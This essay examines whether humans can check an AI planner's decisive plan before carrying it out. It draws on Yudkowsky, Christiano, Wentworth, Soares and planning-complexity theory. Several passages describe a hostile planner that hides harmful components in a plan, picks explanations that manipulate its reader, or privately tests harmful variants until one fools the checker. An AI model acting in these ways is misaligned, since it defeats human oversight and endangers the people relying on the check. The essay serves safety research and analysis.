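# Can the consequences of a strategically decisive plan be verified before it is carried out?

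## The claim that no decisive plan can be checked in advance

One proposal for using a very capable AI safely is to let it only write plans. The AI, called the planner, works out how to reach some goal. People then read the plan, ask questions about it, and carry it out only if the answers satisfy them. Whoever or whatever accepts or rejects the plan is called the checker, which may be a person, a second AI or an ordinary program. Because the planner never acts, even one with bad goals can do harm only through a plan that the checker accepts. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that this approach cannot work for the plans that would matter most.

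When the stakes are small, some software already lets people review an AI's plan before it is carried out. Anthropic's *permission modes*, a page of documentation for the programming assistant Claude Code, describes a "plan mode" in which the assistant reads files and writes a plan but, in most set-ups, cannot edit the user's code until the user approves. In recent versions, though, interactive sessions start by default in a different mode, where a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place. A programmer who approves a bad plan can usually restore the earlier files, but the dispute below is about plans that nobody could undo.

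### The 2012 exchange over tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early version of the proposal in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a critique of the organisation later renamed MIRI. His model was Google Maps, which scores several routes for distance and likely traffic and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change a setting and get another.

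Karnofsky called such software a "tool", as opposed to an "agent". Both first calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed body of data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the best action, its probable intermediate effects, and other actions that scored well. Because the tool isn't programmed to maximise anything through its summary, Karnofsky saw no reason to expect the summary to be deceptive. The tool might still make ordinary errors, such as misinterpreting a question and ranking the wrong option first.

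Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), and in the comments below it Karnofsky turned the idea into a procedure. A program computes the best policy and prints it in readable form. It also answers questions like "What will be its effect on ___?", but it contains no code for carrying out the policy. If the policy looks destructive, people adjust the program, for instance by changing what it maximises, and run it again. Once a policy looks safe, they carry it out by other means. After enough successful rounds, they may automate more of the process.

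Yudkowsky thought the main problem was the first step, computing the best policy. Karnofsky had based the procedure on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a general AI. People can give AIXI goals about the data its sensors receive, but nobody knew how to give it goals about the outside world. Karnofsky answered that he had used AIXI only to make the discussion precise and was not recommending it.

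Yudkowsky also objected to the printing and the answering, and these objections bear more directly on checking. His article had already given two examples of why checking is difficult. In the first, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, and the true explanation is a search tree of billions of possible move sequences, each ending in a position that the machine rates by formula. In the second, a planner offers a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and people cannot even confirm for themselves that the protein will fold into the promised shape.

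The two examples are hard to check for different reasons. A person could follow any single line of the chess tree, but there are too many lines to follow them all. The protein claim is short, but people lack the knowledge to predict how the protein will fold. A laboratory could still check the claim by making the protein and examining it. The protein example is therefore better evidence that reasoning can't verify a plan than that a trial can't. It applies to a plan for the whole world only to the extent that nobody can try such a plan out first.

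Yudkowsky argued that trying to fix this by requiring the plan to be understandable opens new ways to go wrong, because the planner then selects its explanations partly for their effect on the reader. He borrowed an example from a commenter in which someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the planner reports, with very high reliability, that the person will soon die of it. The person despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and fulfills the prediction.

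Karnofsky had tried to avoid this by having a fixed algorithm with no goal of its own explain the plan. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could write one, because choosing which effects to mention requires knowing which effects the listener cares about. Suppose there are two ways to get a grandmother out of a burning house, and one destroys her music collection. A planner with no information about whether music matters may not list the loss. If it tried to list every effect, it would never finish, because every action has an enormous number of them.

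Karnofsky was not persuaded. He replied that Google Maps does not reason as a driver does, and its raw calculations would mean nothing to a driver, but its developers built a display that drivers can judge. Yudkowsky thought the comparison far too easy. He pointed to the winning system in the Netflix Prize, a film-recommendation contest, which blended 107 algorithms and whose recommendations could hardly be explained. Drivers can judge a route because they already know what roads are and why arriving late matters, and this limit of the map example bears on everything that follows. In *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About* (2016), Karnofsky wrote that he had once thought the tool–agent distinction might explain why experts did not worry about advanced AI, but no longer believed they had such a reason. He had changed his mind about the experts, which leaves open whether tools are safer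 than agents.

### What a checker has to establish

The grandmother's records show that "the plan is fine" can mean several things. A checker might have to establish that the plan works, that its side effects are tolerable, and that it does nothing else. Here, a side effect is any consequence other than the goal people chose the plan to achieve. Many side effects come from steps that the goal requires, as when a fire hose ruins the furniture. But a plan can also contain a part that contributes nothing to the goal. In an example from *AGI Ruin*, an AI that designs molecular machines could hide the code for a new superintelligence in the design, and the machines might still do their job perfectly.

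Evidence on one of these matters is of little use for judging the others. For example, a successful trial is good evidence that a plan works, but poor evidence about harms that take twenty years to appear, and almost no evidence about a component that stays inactive until it receives a signal.

The nearest thing to a formal statement of the problem is on Arbital, an online encyclopedia to which Yudkowsky contributed. It concerns a "Task AGI", meaning an artificial general intelligence (an AI with broad, human-level or greater ability) that carries out particular tasks for its users. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* counts systems that only answer questions as one subtype. Yudkowsky, in *Safe plan identification and verification* (2016), defines the problem as how to instruct such a system so that

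- (a) it can identify outcomes in which it has fulfilled the task;
- (b) it can generate an acceptable plan for reaching some of those outcomes without bad side effects;
- (c) the user can verify, by asking further questions, that the plan really is acceptable.

Parts (a) and (b) are about the planner, and part (c) is about the user. A system could therefore produce an excellent plan and leave the problem unsolved, because nobody could tell that the plan was excellent. Part (c) is also close to what Karnofsky suggested four years earlier and has the same weakness. If the planner supplies the answers to the questions, the user is checking the plan with the planner's help.

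### Decisive plans and pivotal acts

A strategically decisive plan would, if it succeeded, permanently change the world's strategic situation, for example by ending the danger that someone builds a catastrophic AI. Yudkowsky uses the term "pivotal act" for the single large action that such a plan would carry out.

Yudkowsky cares about such deeds because he sees AI development as a race. In point 4 of *AGI Ruin*, he estimates that roughly two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, about five others will be able to as well. The first developer therefore gains little by building a safe but weak system, because someone else will soon build a strong one. He concludes in point 6 that the first developer must use its AI to do something large enough to stop the others.

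His stock example is "burn all GPUs", which means destroying the graphics processors on which developers train and run AI. He does not advocate it. Tiny machines would have to find every chip in an immensely complicated open environment, which he thinks would make the task needlessly hard to align. He uses the example as a "mild overestimate" of the power that a real pivotal act would need, so his argument does not depend on anyone wanting to do it. He chose it partly because the candidates he takes seriously are all politically unacceptable to discuss.

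To approve a GPU-burning plan, a checker would have to judge whether the machines could find the chips, what would happen to the hospitals, power grids and armies that depend on them, and whether the machines would stop when the chips were gone. The second question is largely about people and governments, so chemistry could not answer it.

Some people accept that the danger has to end but not that a single act must end it. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), eight researchers at Google's AI laboratory rated each point of the essay, and point 6 was among those they disagreed with most. They objected to the idea of a discrete, unilateral action by a small group. One of them thought that an understandable strategy on a human timescale would probably be enough. The difference matters for checking because people can correct a slow, public strategy along the way.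 The term "decisive plan" covers both a single act and a slow strategy, so a result about pivotal acts does not necessarily hold for every decisive plan.

### Three grounds for trusting an AI's action

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, has asked what could justify someone about to launch a powerful AI in being even 50% confident that it will perform a pivotal act and that things will go well. He sorts the possible answers very roughly into three kinds.

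- *Judging the output.* People have reviewed what the AI is going to do, closely enough that its motives no longer matter.
- *Understanding its thinking.* People may not know what it will do, but they know how it arrives at its plans and what it was looking for.
- *Relying on precedent.* The AI has done many similar tasks, and people have trained the faults out of it.

Whether anyone can verify a decisive plan before carrying it out is a question about the first ground. Joe Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2024) similarly distinguishes "output-focused" verification, which examines the output itself, from "process-focused" verification, which examines whatever produced it.

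Soares is pessimistic about all three grounds, though least so about understanding the AI's thinking. One of his two objections to judging the output is the protein problem again. The plan might be a long string of motor commands that makes DNA for a protein factory, which builds a further factory, and a reader would struggle to confirm that the plan does this and nothing else.

The other objection is newer. He says a real plan is more like a tree than a story. For example, the plan might be to build a laboratory, run experiments, think about the results, and then design the machines. In a contingent plan like this, later steps depend on what the planner observes, so the dangerous part does not exist yet when the checker reads the plan. Approving it means trusting whatever the planner will think later, which relies on the second ground. The objection looks sound against approving the whole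 plan once, at the start. It has less force if the planner must come back for approval at each branch, but then there must be time to stop, and mistakes in the early steps must be recoverable.

### The argument of "AGI Ruin"

Yudkowsky's own case against judging the output takes up points 28 to 30 of the essay. Laid out as premises, it runs as follows.

1. In the domain where people use it, the planner is smarter than they are. It searches options that they do not, and they cannot foresee them all. (Point 28. Empirical: a forecast about future systems.)
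2. A plan has its consequences in the real world, which is huge and which nobody fully knows, so people cannot tell by inspecting the plan whether those consequences will be good. (Point 29. The ignorance is an empirical fact; what follows from it for inspection is a further empirical claim.)
3. A pivotal act that people cannot already perform relies on something that the planner has found out and they have not: at the least, that a certain sequence of actions leads to the result they want. (Point 30. Nearly true by definition.)
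4. People who lacked that knowledge cannot use their own to work out all the results of the sequence. (Point 30. Empirical.)
5. If people can fully understand the effects of a system's plan before it runs, the system is much weaker than they are in that domain. (Point 30. Empirical.)
6. No system that weak can supply a pivotal act. (Point 7, on which point 30 relies. Empirical.)

*Conclusion:* no output of an AI is both powerful enough to save the world and safe to use because people checked it first.

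Yudkowsky's claim is about what people can do in time and on the first attempt that counts, not about what is possible in principle. He writes that people could solve the problems on his list if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

Premise 1 explains why people cannot predict what the planner will propose, but it does not follow that they cannot check the proposal. A checker has to assess only the one plan proposed, not survey all the options. A chess player who would never have found a winning move may still see at once why it wins. Concluding that people cannot judge a plan they would not have thought of requires premises 2 and 4.

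Premise 2 does not establish the conclusion by itself either. Every law and every new drug also takes effect in a world that nobody fully knows, and people approve some of them with good reason. If Yudkowsky is right, the planner's output differs from these because it may rely on regularities that its readers have never heard of. Elsewhere in the essay he compares this to showing someone in the thirteenth century the complete design of an air conditioner. That person could study every part and still not see why the air comes out cold.

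Most of the disagreement is about the step from premise 3 to premise 4. People who did not know a fact beforehand may still be able to confirm it once someone tells them. How often they can depends on the generation-verification gap, the difference in difficulty between finding a solution and checking one.

The words "all" and "fully" in premises 4 and 5 also set a high standard, since nobody knows all the effects of anything. But the essay's standard for success is very low. Yudkowsky would accept a powerful AI that did the job with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. A checker who only had to rule out outcomes of that kind could leave many other effects unexamined.

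He could reply using the comparison he attaches to premise 5, that nobody could fully vouch for the plans of an unaligned human as smart as themselves who was trying to fool them. The effects a checker overlooks are more or less random if the planner is honest, but a hostile planner will have put the harm there. So the low standard helps a good deal with an honest planner and much less with a hostile one. This is a problem for the proposal, because the reason for checking plans was to be safe even when the planner's motives are bad.

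Yudkowsky and Soares have since applied the same claim to AI-generated solutions to the alignment problem, the problem of giving an AI goals that people would want it to have. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that humans cannot tell which proposed solutions are right, though they call this a secondary objection to asking AIs to solve the problem.

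The ratings by eight DeepMind researchers are a small sample from one laboratory, but they give some idea of which premises other specialists accept. Point 28 was among those with the most agreement. Two comments on point 29 also expressed agreement, one of them strongly, though the other added that people might still judge consequences by evaluating the reasoning behind a plan. Point 30 was among the most controversial, and both comments on it expressed disagreement, one on the grounds that verification is easier than generation and the other because of the pivotal-act framing.

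In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI on human feedback, calls the claim that humans could not verify pivotal acts "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He argues that in research and development, checking a solution is nearly always much easier than finding one. He also rejects the notion of a pivotal act, because he thinks aligned AI systems could greatly reduce the danger through many contributions, such as better alignment research and convincing demonstrations of the risk, none of which would have to be decisive on its own.

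## When checking a plan is easier than finding one

Christiano's claim about research and development resembles a well-known conjecture in computer science. The conjecture concerns problems such as deciding whether any choice of values for the yes-or-no variables in a formula like "(A or not B) and (not A or C)" makes the whole formula true. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ choices, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every such formula. But a reader can test a proposed choice by going through the formula once.

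Problems like this belong to a class called NP. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate, a fairly short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. Polynomial time means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which is the usual mathematical definition of "quickly". The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Most specialists believe that NP is larger than P, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, a computer can check solutions to some problems quickly but can't find them quickly.

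John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks people draw too broad a conclusion from this. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), he points out that computer scientists define NP to include only problems whose solutions are easy to check. The conjecture therefore doesn't cover problems whose solutions are hard to check.

His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops instead of running forever. This is easy, since a program that prints a single word will do. But checking an arbitrary candidate is impossible in general, because no method can correctly determine for every program whether it halts.

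### Sending back what nobody can confirm

Christiano replied in the post's comments that a checker doesn't have to decide every case. If he asks for a program that halts and can't tell whether the one he receives does, he wrote, "I'm just going to send it back." He compared this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile is 6.0000001 inches tall, checking it takes very precise instruments, but he can ask for a taller one.

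A strict checker for whether programs halt might accept only those with no loops and no functions that call themselves. Every such program halts, so the checker never wrongly accepts one, and it runs quickly. But it rejects most useful software, and even a program that repeats a step ten times and then stops. A better checker could allow loops that run a fixed number of times, or accept any program that comes with a proof that it halts. Each change lets the checker accept more of the programs that halt, though for some of them the shortest proof is too long for anyone to read.

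The same rule, applied to plans, rejects every safe plan that nobody can show to be safe. If every decisive plan is too hard to confirm as safe, the checker will reject them all, which protects people from the planner but leaves them no safer from anyone else's AI.

The rule also works only when the checker knows that it is unsure, so it gives no protection against a harmful plan that looks obviously fine. Wentworth's main reply was that an adversary would look for cases that fool both the person and the person's method of checking, rather than borderline ones. Asking again also gives a hostile planner another attempt.

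How hard a plan is to check depends a lot on what the proposer hands over with it. One commenter gave the example of multiplying two large primes. Anyone can do this, but someone who receives only the product will find it very hard to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. If the proposer also supplies the factors, the check is quick. A checker can insist on this kind of help, and an honest planner will want to give it.

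Not every claim has such a certificate. Another commenter considered the claim that a plan contains no hidden message that would end the world. Someone who finds such a message can show it to everyone, but there may be no short way to show that none exists. Computer scientists use the name co-NP for the class of problems whose "no" answers have certificates that can be checked quickly. The claim that a plan has no catastrophic side effect has the same form, because it covers everything the plan might do.

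### A list of actions in a known world

Researchers on automated planning have directly compared checking a plan with finding one. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) uses a very simple model in which the world is a list of conditions, each true or false. An action makes certain conditions true or false, but only if its preconditions hold. The planner knows the starting state and the effects of every action, and nothing happens by chance.

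Suppose that block C stands on block A, while A and B stand on a table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C, and only one block can move at a time. Someone proposes moving C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. A checker applies the actions one by one:

1. Nothing is on C, so it can move to the table. This leaves A clear.
2. B and C are both clear, so B can move onto C.
3. A and B are both clear, so A can move onto B, and the tower is complete.

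With ten blocks, the model has 900 possible actions. The planner has to choose among them, while the checker looks up only the ones in the plan. (Blocks are easy for the planner too, because it can put every block on the table and build the tower from the bottom.)

Bylander proved that, in general, deciding whether a plan exists that reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time, and a PSPACE-complete problem is as hard as any in that class. PSPACE contains all of NP, and specialists believe that it also contains much harder problems.

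A plan may be too long to check, despite the checker's seemingly enormous advantage. A world with 100 true-or-false conditions has about 10³⁰ possible states, and even the shortest plan may have to pass through exponentially many of them. Nobody could check that many actions, even though each check is quick.

Checking a plan can be much easier than finding one if plans stay short. Bylander showed that if actions can make conditions true but never false, the shortest plan has no more actions than there are conditions. Finding a plan is then NP-complete, so a solution is quick to check but, if P ≠ NP as is widely conjectured, can be very hard to find. Few real projects fit this description, since even spending money makes a condition false. It is still partly unknown which kinds of planning problem have this advantage. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* (Edelkamp, Fink and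 colleagues, 2026) studies planning problems in which each action has one precondition and one effect, a case whose exact difficulty was still open.

### Plans whose results are uncertain

Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (1998), add chance to the model. Their example is a sand castle. Each attempt to dig a moat works half the time. An attempt to build the castle works with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there isn't. Consider the plan "dig, dig, build". Two attempts at digging produce a moat with probability 3/4, so the plan succeeds with probability

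(3/4 × 1/2) + (1/4 × 1/4) = 0.4375.

The checker has to decide whether this probability is above some threshold, while the planner has to find out whether there is a plan of limited size whose probability is above it.

Both tasks are much easier if someone can list every possible state of the world. Checking a plan is then in PL, a class inside P, and can be done quickly with sums like the one above. But people usually describe a world by facts that may be true or false, and 100 such facts again give about 10³⁰ states. Checking a plan is then PP-complete. Solving a PP problem means deciding whether more than half of all possible outcomes pass some quick test, so it may involve counting outcomes, whereas an NP problem involves finding just one.

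The proof uses a plan with a single action, which sets the variables of a formula at random and reaches the goal if the formula comes out true. Checking whether the plan succeeds more than half the time requires determining whether more than half of all choices of values satisfy the formula. Even a one-step plan can therefore have consequences that are infeasible to compute.

Finding a good plan in such a world is harder still. It is complete for NP^PP, which roughly means that it involves guessing a plan and then solving a PP problem to evaluate it. Each of the classes P, NP, PP, NP^PP and PSPACE contains the ones before it, and specialists generally believe that the later ones are all larger than P. In the table, "finding" means deciding whether a good enough plan exists. The first row comes from Bylander and the others from Littman and colleagues, who limit the size of the plan.

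| Plan and world | Evaluating a given plan | Finding a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list, no chance, world described by facts | Polynomial in the length of the list | PSPACE-complete |
| Fixed list or branching plan, chance, every state listed | PL-complete | NP-complete |
| Fixed list or branching plan, chance, world described by facts | PP-complete | NP^PP-complete |
| Order of steps partly open, judged by the average order, every state listed | PP-complete | NP-complete |
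| Plan with loops, world described by facts | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

The third row is the most relevant to a decisive plan. In that case, checking a plan is probably easier than finding one, but still infeasible in the worst case, because a PP-complete problem is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

In the fourth row, checking is probably harder than finding. A plan may list its steps but leave some of their order open. One sand-castle plan has three attempts at digging and two at building, and it succeeds with probability 0.656 or 0.672, depending on the order. The checker has to account for every permitted order, and there may be a vast number of them, while the planner can propose a plan with only one. This is Wentworth's pattern within planning, and Christiano's remedy works very well here. Whenever a plan with an open order passes the threshold, some plan with a fixed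 order passes too, so the checker can reject all open-order plans without lowering the achievable probability of success, though some flexibility is lost.

These results are all about exact answers in the worst case. Bylander mentions other work of his in which most problems can be solved efficiently, under certain assumptions about how they arise. An estimate may also be enough. If a computer runs a plan 10,000 times with simulated coin tosses, the estimated success rate will usually be within about one percentage point of the true one. But a disaster with a probability of one in a million would most likely not occur in any of the runs.

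The theorems also assume that the checker has a complete and correct description of what every action does, which no real checker of a decisive plan would have. They therefore can't settle the dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano. They do show that checking a plan isn't guaranteed to be feasible just because it is easier than finding one, even when the checker knows the world's rules perfectly.

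### A plan that branches like a tree

Soares described a real plan as "less like a story and more like a tree". Suppose a contingent plan calls for twenty yes-or-no observations, such as whether an experiment works or whether a government objects, and each answer can change everything that follows. The plan has two branches after the first observation, four after the second, and 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, after the twentieth. A person who spent one minute on each branch, eight hours every day, would need about six years. With thirty observations, it would take more than 6,000 years.

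The checker can avoid visiting every branch if many of them lead to the same place. Littman and colleagues pair each step of the plan with each state that the world might be in at that step, and treat all histories that arrive at the same pair as one. In the sand-castle plan, it doesn't matter which attempt at digging produced the moat. Write p(s, k) for the probability of reaching the goal from pair s with k steps left, and t(s, s′) for the probability of moving from s to s′. Then

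p(s, k + 1) = Σ t(s, s′) · p(s′, k),

where the sum runs over every possible next pair s′. The checker begins at the end of the plan, where the success or failure of each pair is plain, and works backwards.

Suppose that, at each of the twenty observations, the project is in one of 100 situations and the checker can ignore how it got there. The checker then has at most 20 × 100 × 2 = 4,000 transitions to examine, which takes a little over eight working days at a minute each. But if all twenty answers continue to matter, there may be over a million different situations by the end, and the method saves no time.

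Two other kinds of structure would help. If the observations concern parts of the project that don't affect each other, the checker can examine each part alone. A plan may also contain a rule that holds on every branch, such as all the machines losing power after thirty days. The checker can then try to confirm the rule without reading the branches, but it must also confirm that nothing on any branch can disable the rule.

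People can impose some of this structure on the planner by rejecting any plan whose later steps depend on more than a short list of declared facts. But they can't stop earlier events that aren't on the list from affecting what happens when the plan is carried out. This may be a fairly small problem in an engineering project, where the next step depends on whether the laboratory has a working protein and not on how it got one. It is a larger problem when a plan involves governments, because they remember who deceived them ten steps earlier and may act on it at any time.

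Soares's own example is harder to check than a tree of twenty written observations, because his planner would keep experimenting until it found something that worked, which makes the plan a loop. In the model of Littman and colleagues, plans with loops are PSPACE-complete to evaluate even with only one action and no chance events, so checking loses its advantage over finding a plan in the worst case. Some loops are still easy to check. For example, trying to build the sand castle until it stands is certain to succeed eventually. Soares's loop is not one of these, because his planner would also invent new steps along the way.

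### What everyday experience supports

Most people who think checking is easier than finding did not get the idea from complexity theory. A reader of Christiano's essay asked him for examples, and he drew mainly on fields he had worked in.

- *Papers.* In theoretical computer science, a mediocre researcher can recognise an important new idea without being able to produce one. In machine learning, readers may also need to see the code or an independent replication.
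- *Software.* Judging whether someone has written a good program is easier than writing it, provided the judge can use the program, get clear explanations and see good tests.
- *Physics.* It is much easier to confirm that general relativity explains known phenomena than to come up with the theory.
- *Hardware.* It is much easier to verify that a graphics processor or a quantum computer is good than to build one.

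These are strong examples of checking being easier than finding, but several depend on trying the thing out. Christiano said it was completely clear that hardware is easier to check than to devise if people can run experiments on the machine. He thought the same was almost certainly true when judging a design and a manufacturing process, which is the case closest to judging a plan before anyone carries it out, but he had less personal experience to go on there.

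Wentworth answered with the problem of choosing experts. A billionaire might be able to pay for a cure for cancer if someone knew how to deliver one, but couldn't tell that person from the thousands who wrongly claim to. Another commenter objected that even someone who can't recognise a good hacker can see whether a particular hack works. Wentworth replied that a good programmer also cares whether other people can understand and change the code, which a beginner wouldn't think to ask about. In his view, much of an expert's skill lies in knowing which questions to ask, so a checker without that skill can run every test it has thought of and still miss the problem.

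In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth extends this to nearly everything in his house. He expects that if he studied a random item closely, he would usually find a flaw that he hadn't noticed, that made his life worse, and that would have been worth paying to fix. If so, a person who delegates work to an AI would miss flaws in that work too. He argues that choosing the best refrigerator by his own long-term values isn't a problem in NP, because he can't write down a test for which one is best. Even a proof wouldn't help, since he couldn't tell whether its assumptions about his values were right.

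A commenter objected that choosing a refrigerator isn't a problem in the complexity theorist's sense, because nobody has stated it exactly. This seems right, but it doesn't make the checker's work easier. Someone checking whether a decisive plan's side effects are tolerable also lacks an exact definition of "tolerable".

Wentworth's best-known example, described in *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* (2022), is a portable air conditioner that buyers rated 4.7 out of 5. It blows hot air from the room out of the window through a single hose, and warm air from outside then leaks in elsewhere to replace it. Buyers notice the cool air at the front of the machine but don't connect the machine with the leak. A second hose would fix the leak, and he later found similar hoses on sale for about $20.

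Christiano replied below that post that the loss is only about 25–30% and that experts know about it. The official American efficiency rating takes it into account, and professional reviewers had often preferred one-hose machines for convenience. Wentworth then read the rules behind the rating, which give 80% of the weight to a test in which the outside air is only 3°F warmer than the inside air, so the leak hardly matters. Christiano agreed that this overrated one-hose machines, but thought it changed the result by less than a factor of two.

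Wentworth also ran a test and published his measure in advance. *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022) reports that he had expected a second hose to increase the difference between outdoor and indoor temperature by at least 50%, while Christiano had expected 33–43%. The actual increase was 10% on the low fan setting and 19% on the high one. When Wentworth instead used the room's temperature with the machine off as the baseline, two hoses did about twice as well as one. He warned readers to be suspicious of this second analysis because he had not planned it. A commenter who had designed consumer products said that the machine had served its purpose with one hose by cooling the room to a comfortable temperature.

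This case partly supports each side. Two careful people understood the mechanism and still chose a measure that mostly missed it, which supports Wentworth's view that knowing what to measure is hard. But experts had known about the leak for years, and an interested buyer could learn about it in an afternoon. Wentworth's larger claim, that most products have such flaws, remains untested, and he says testing it would be expensive.

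### Easier than finding, but easy enough?

Christiano and Wentworth are partly answering different questions. Suppose people would need 10,000 years to find a certain plan and 100 years to check it. Checking would be a hundred times faster than finding the plan, but still too slow to help if a rival will build a dangerous AI in two years. Whether checking is easy enough depends on how much time is available and how much harm accepting one bad plan could do.

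In their exchange about the halting example, Wentworth wrote that if missing an error in a paper meant a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review papers. Christiano answered that nobody would feel competent to write them either. He argued that to delegate work to AI, it is enough to have a meaningful chance of catching cheating. This argument is persuasive for ordinary work, where people can repair a mistake and stop using a system that cheats, but much less so for a plan that people carry out once and cannot undo.

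Language models can also learn to recognise a correct answer before they can produce it. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) reports this in eight models trained on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. After further training on new answers to the same questions, the models gave the new answers when asked, but could still confirm the old ones as correct when asked to check them. The experiment tested memory for simple facts, which is far from judging a plan, but it shows that a system can be better at checking than at answering and still accept false statements.

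Human experts can also accept a false answer for a long time. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. His method swaps colours along chains of neighbouring countries, and relies on the fact that a yellow and blue chain cannot cross a red and green one. According to MacTutor's *The four colour theorem*, the proof won Kempe great acclaim, and he later published two improved versions. Percy Heawood found the flaw eleven years after the first version appeared. Sipka's *Alfred Bray Kempe's "Proof" of the Four-Color Theorem* explains that Heawood gave an example on which Kempe's procedure fails, and that no other mathematician had noticed the difficulty.

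The conditions for checking the proof were good because the argument was public, the subject was exact, and nobody was trying to deceive anyone. It is unclear how many people read the proof closely, so the eleven years show how long a false proof can stay accepted but don't measure how much work it takes to find such a flaw. Once Heawood produced his example, others could confirm that the procedure failed on it, which fits Christiano's view that a flaw is easy to recognise when someone points it out.

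Kempe's mistake also did little damage. Four colours are enough, and MacTutor's *Image of Alfred Kempe* notes that his argument is still the basis of the computer-aided proof that came about a century later. Computers can now catch gaps like Kempe's by checking every step of a proof. But a decisive plan with a comparable gap might be carried out long before anyone found the gap.

Checking a plan is harder when its proposer is deceptive. Christiano thinks that someone who tries as hard as possible to make hardware that people will think is useful will usually end up making useful hardware. Someone may also succeed in making useless hardware that seems useful, but he thinks this is much harder, and that recognising a good argument against the hardware is easier than building the deception.

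Christiano's evidence includes a competition in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. He looked at some of the results and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone pointed it out. Wentworth objected that people would mostly fail to notice the examples that count against this, so their absence from the record proves little. Christiano replied that disputes about software can be settled by demonstration. If Alice says that a program has a security hole and nobody can follow her reasoning, she can prove it by breaking into the system. A critic who finds a fatal flaw in a decisive plan often couldn't demonstrate it, and would have to persuade the checker by argument alone.

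## How searching for a plan exploits a checker's mistakes

A bad plan can get past a checker even when nobody intends to deceive. A planner usually considers many plans, and if it proposes the one the checker will rate highest, it will tend to choose plans that the checker overrates. The damage from this selection depends partly on the checker's mistakes and partly on the mix of plans the planner chooses from.

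### What a typical successful plan would do

Bensinger (2023), in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, argues that powerful plans are themselves dangerous, whoever carries them out. He imagines drawing a plan at random, weighted by length, from all the plans that could be written in a formal language. We know only that the plan would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technical goal, such as whole-brain emulation (a working copy of a human brain in software). He thinks carrying out such a plan would very probably kill everyone.

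He gives two main reasons. A goal this hard usually takes knowledge and technology that could also do a great deal of damage. And gathering resources and removing threats helps with almost any goal, so a plan that does both is more likely to succeed. People need food, water and air that the plan could use for something else, and they might build a rival AI.

Wentworth makes a similar argument in *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a partly fictionalised conversation. He thinks most plans that would cure cancer involve gaining power in ways that are bad for people, so someone who could recognise a good plan would still have to read a huge number of bad ones first. He thinks many people instead imagine that if they asked an AI for 100 plans, about half would be reasonable.

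Richard Ngo, whose debates with Yudkowsky had prompted that post, objected in a comment that the same argument seems to apply to beating a chess grandmaster, which programs do harmlessly by searching through options and evaluating their consequences. Ngo was willing to accept the argument for taking over the galaxy, but he didn't see how it showed whether curing cancer is more like that or more like chess. One reply was that chess is safe because programmers can describe every option the program has. That helps a checker only if the options can be listed, which is unlikely for a decisive plan.

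Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, criticized the comparison with random plans. He wrote that training is nothing like drawing at random from all the neural networks that perform well, and that human brains also came from a search process, yet human plans don't look random. In a later comment he added that any way of making plans can be described as a random draw from some distribution. Bensinger therefore has to specify which distribution AI planners draw from and how it differs from the human one. Pope expects training on human data to make the two distributions at least somewhat alike.

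Another commenter cited evidence that ordinary training produces networks much like those found by trying random settings until one performs well. This answers only part of Pope's objection, because a network drawn at random from those that predict human writing well would still reflect human writing, and its plans need not resemble random strings of instructions.

Bensinger concedes in a footnote that neither random plans nor human plans are a good model of what AI systems produce. He argues that people trust plans because the plans they know are weak or come from other people, and that a powerful AI's plans will be neither weak nor human. This is a reasonable warning against assuming that proposals are safe, but it doesn't establish that nearly all of them are lethal. The dispute is about how many of the proposals a checker receives are harmful.

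### What happens when a planner can try again

Suppose one proposed plan in five is harmful, and the checker passes 90% of harmless plans and 2% of harmful ones. Out of 1,000 proposed plans, it accepts 720 of the 800 harmless ones and 4 of the 200 harmful ones, so about 0.55% of the accepted plans are harmful.

The share of accepted plans that are harmful depends heavily on the share of proposals that are harmful. If 999 in 1,000 proposals were harmful, as someone who shares Bensinger's view might expect, about 96% of the plans that the same checker accepted would be harmful. If only one in 100 proposals were harmful, about 0.02% of the accepted plans would be. Pope's objection is consistent with a low share of harmful proposals but doesn't include an estimate of it.

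Now suppose the harmful fifth of plans comes from a hostile planner that can test variants in private and submit one that passes. If each variant has an independent 2% chance of passing, the probability that at least one of n variants passes is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. Harmless plans still get only one attempt.

| Harmful variants tested | Chance that at least one passes | Harmful share of accepted plans |
|---|---|---|
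| 1 | 2% | 0.55% |
| 10 | 18% | 4.8% |
| 50 | 64% | 15% |
| 500 | 99.996% | 22% |

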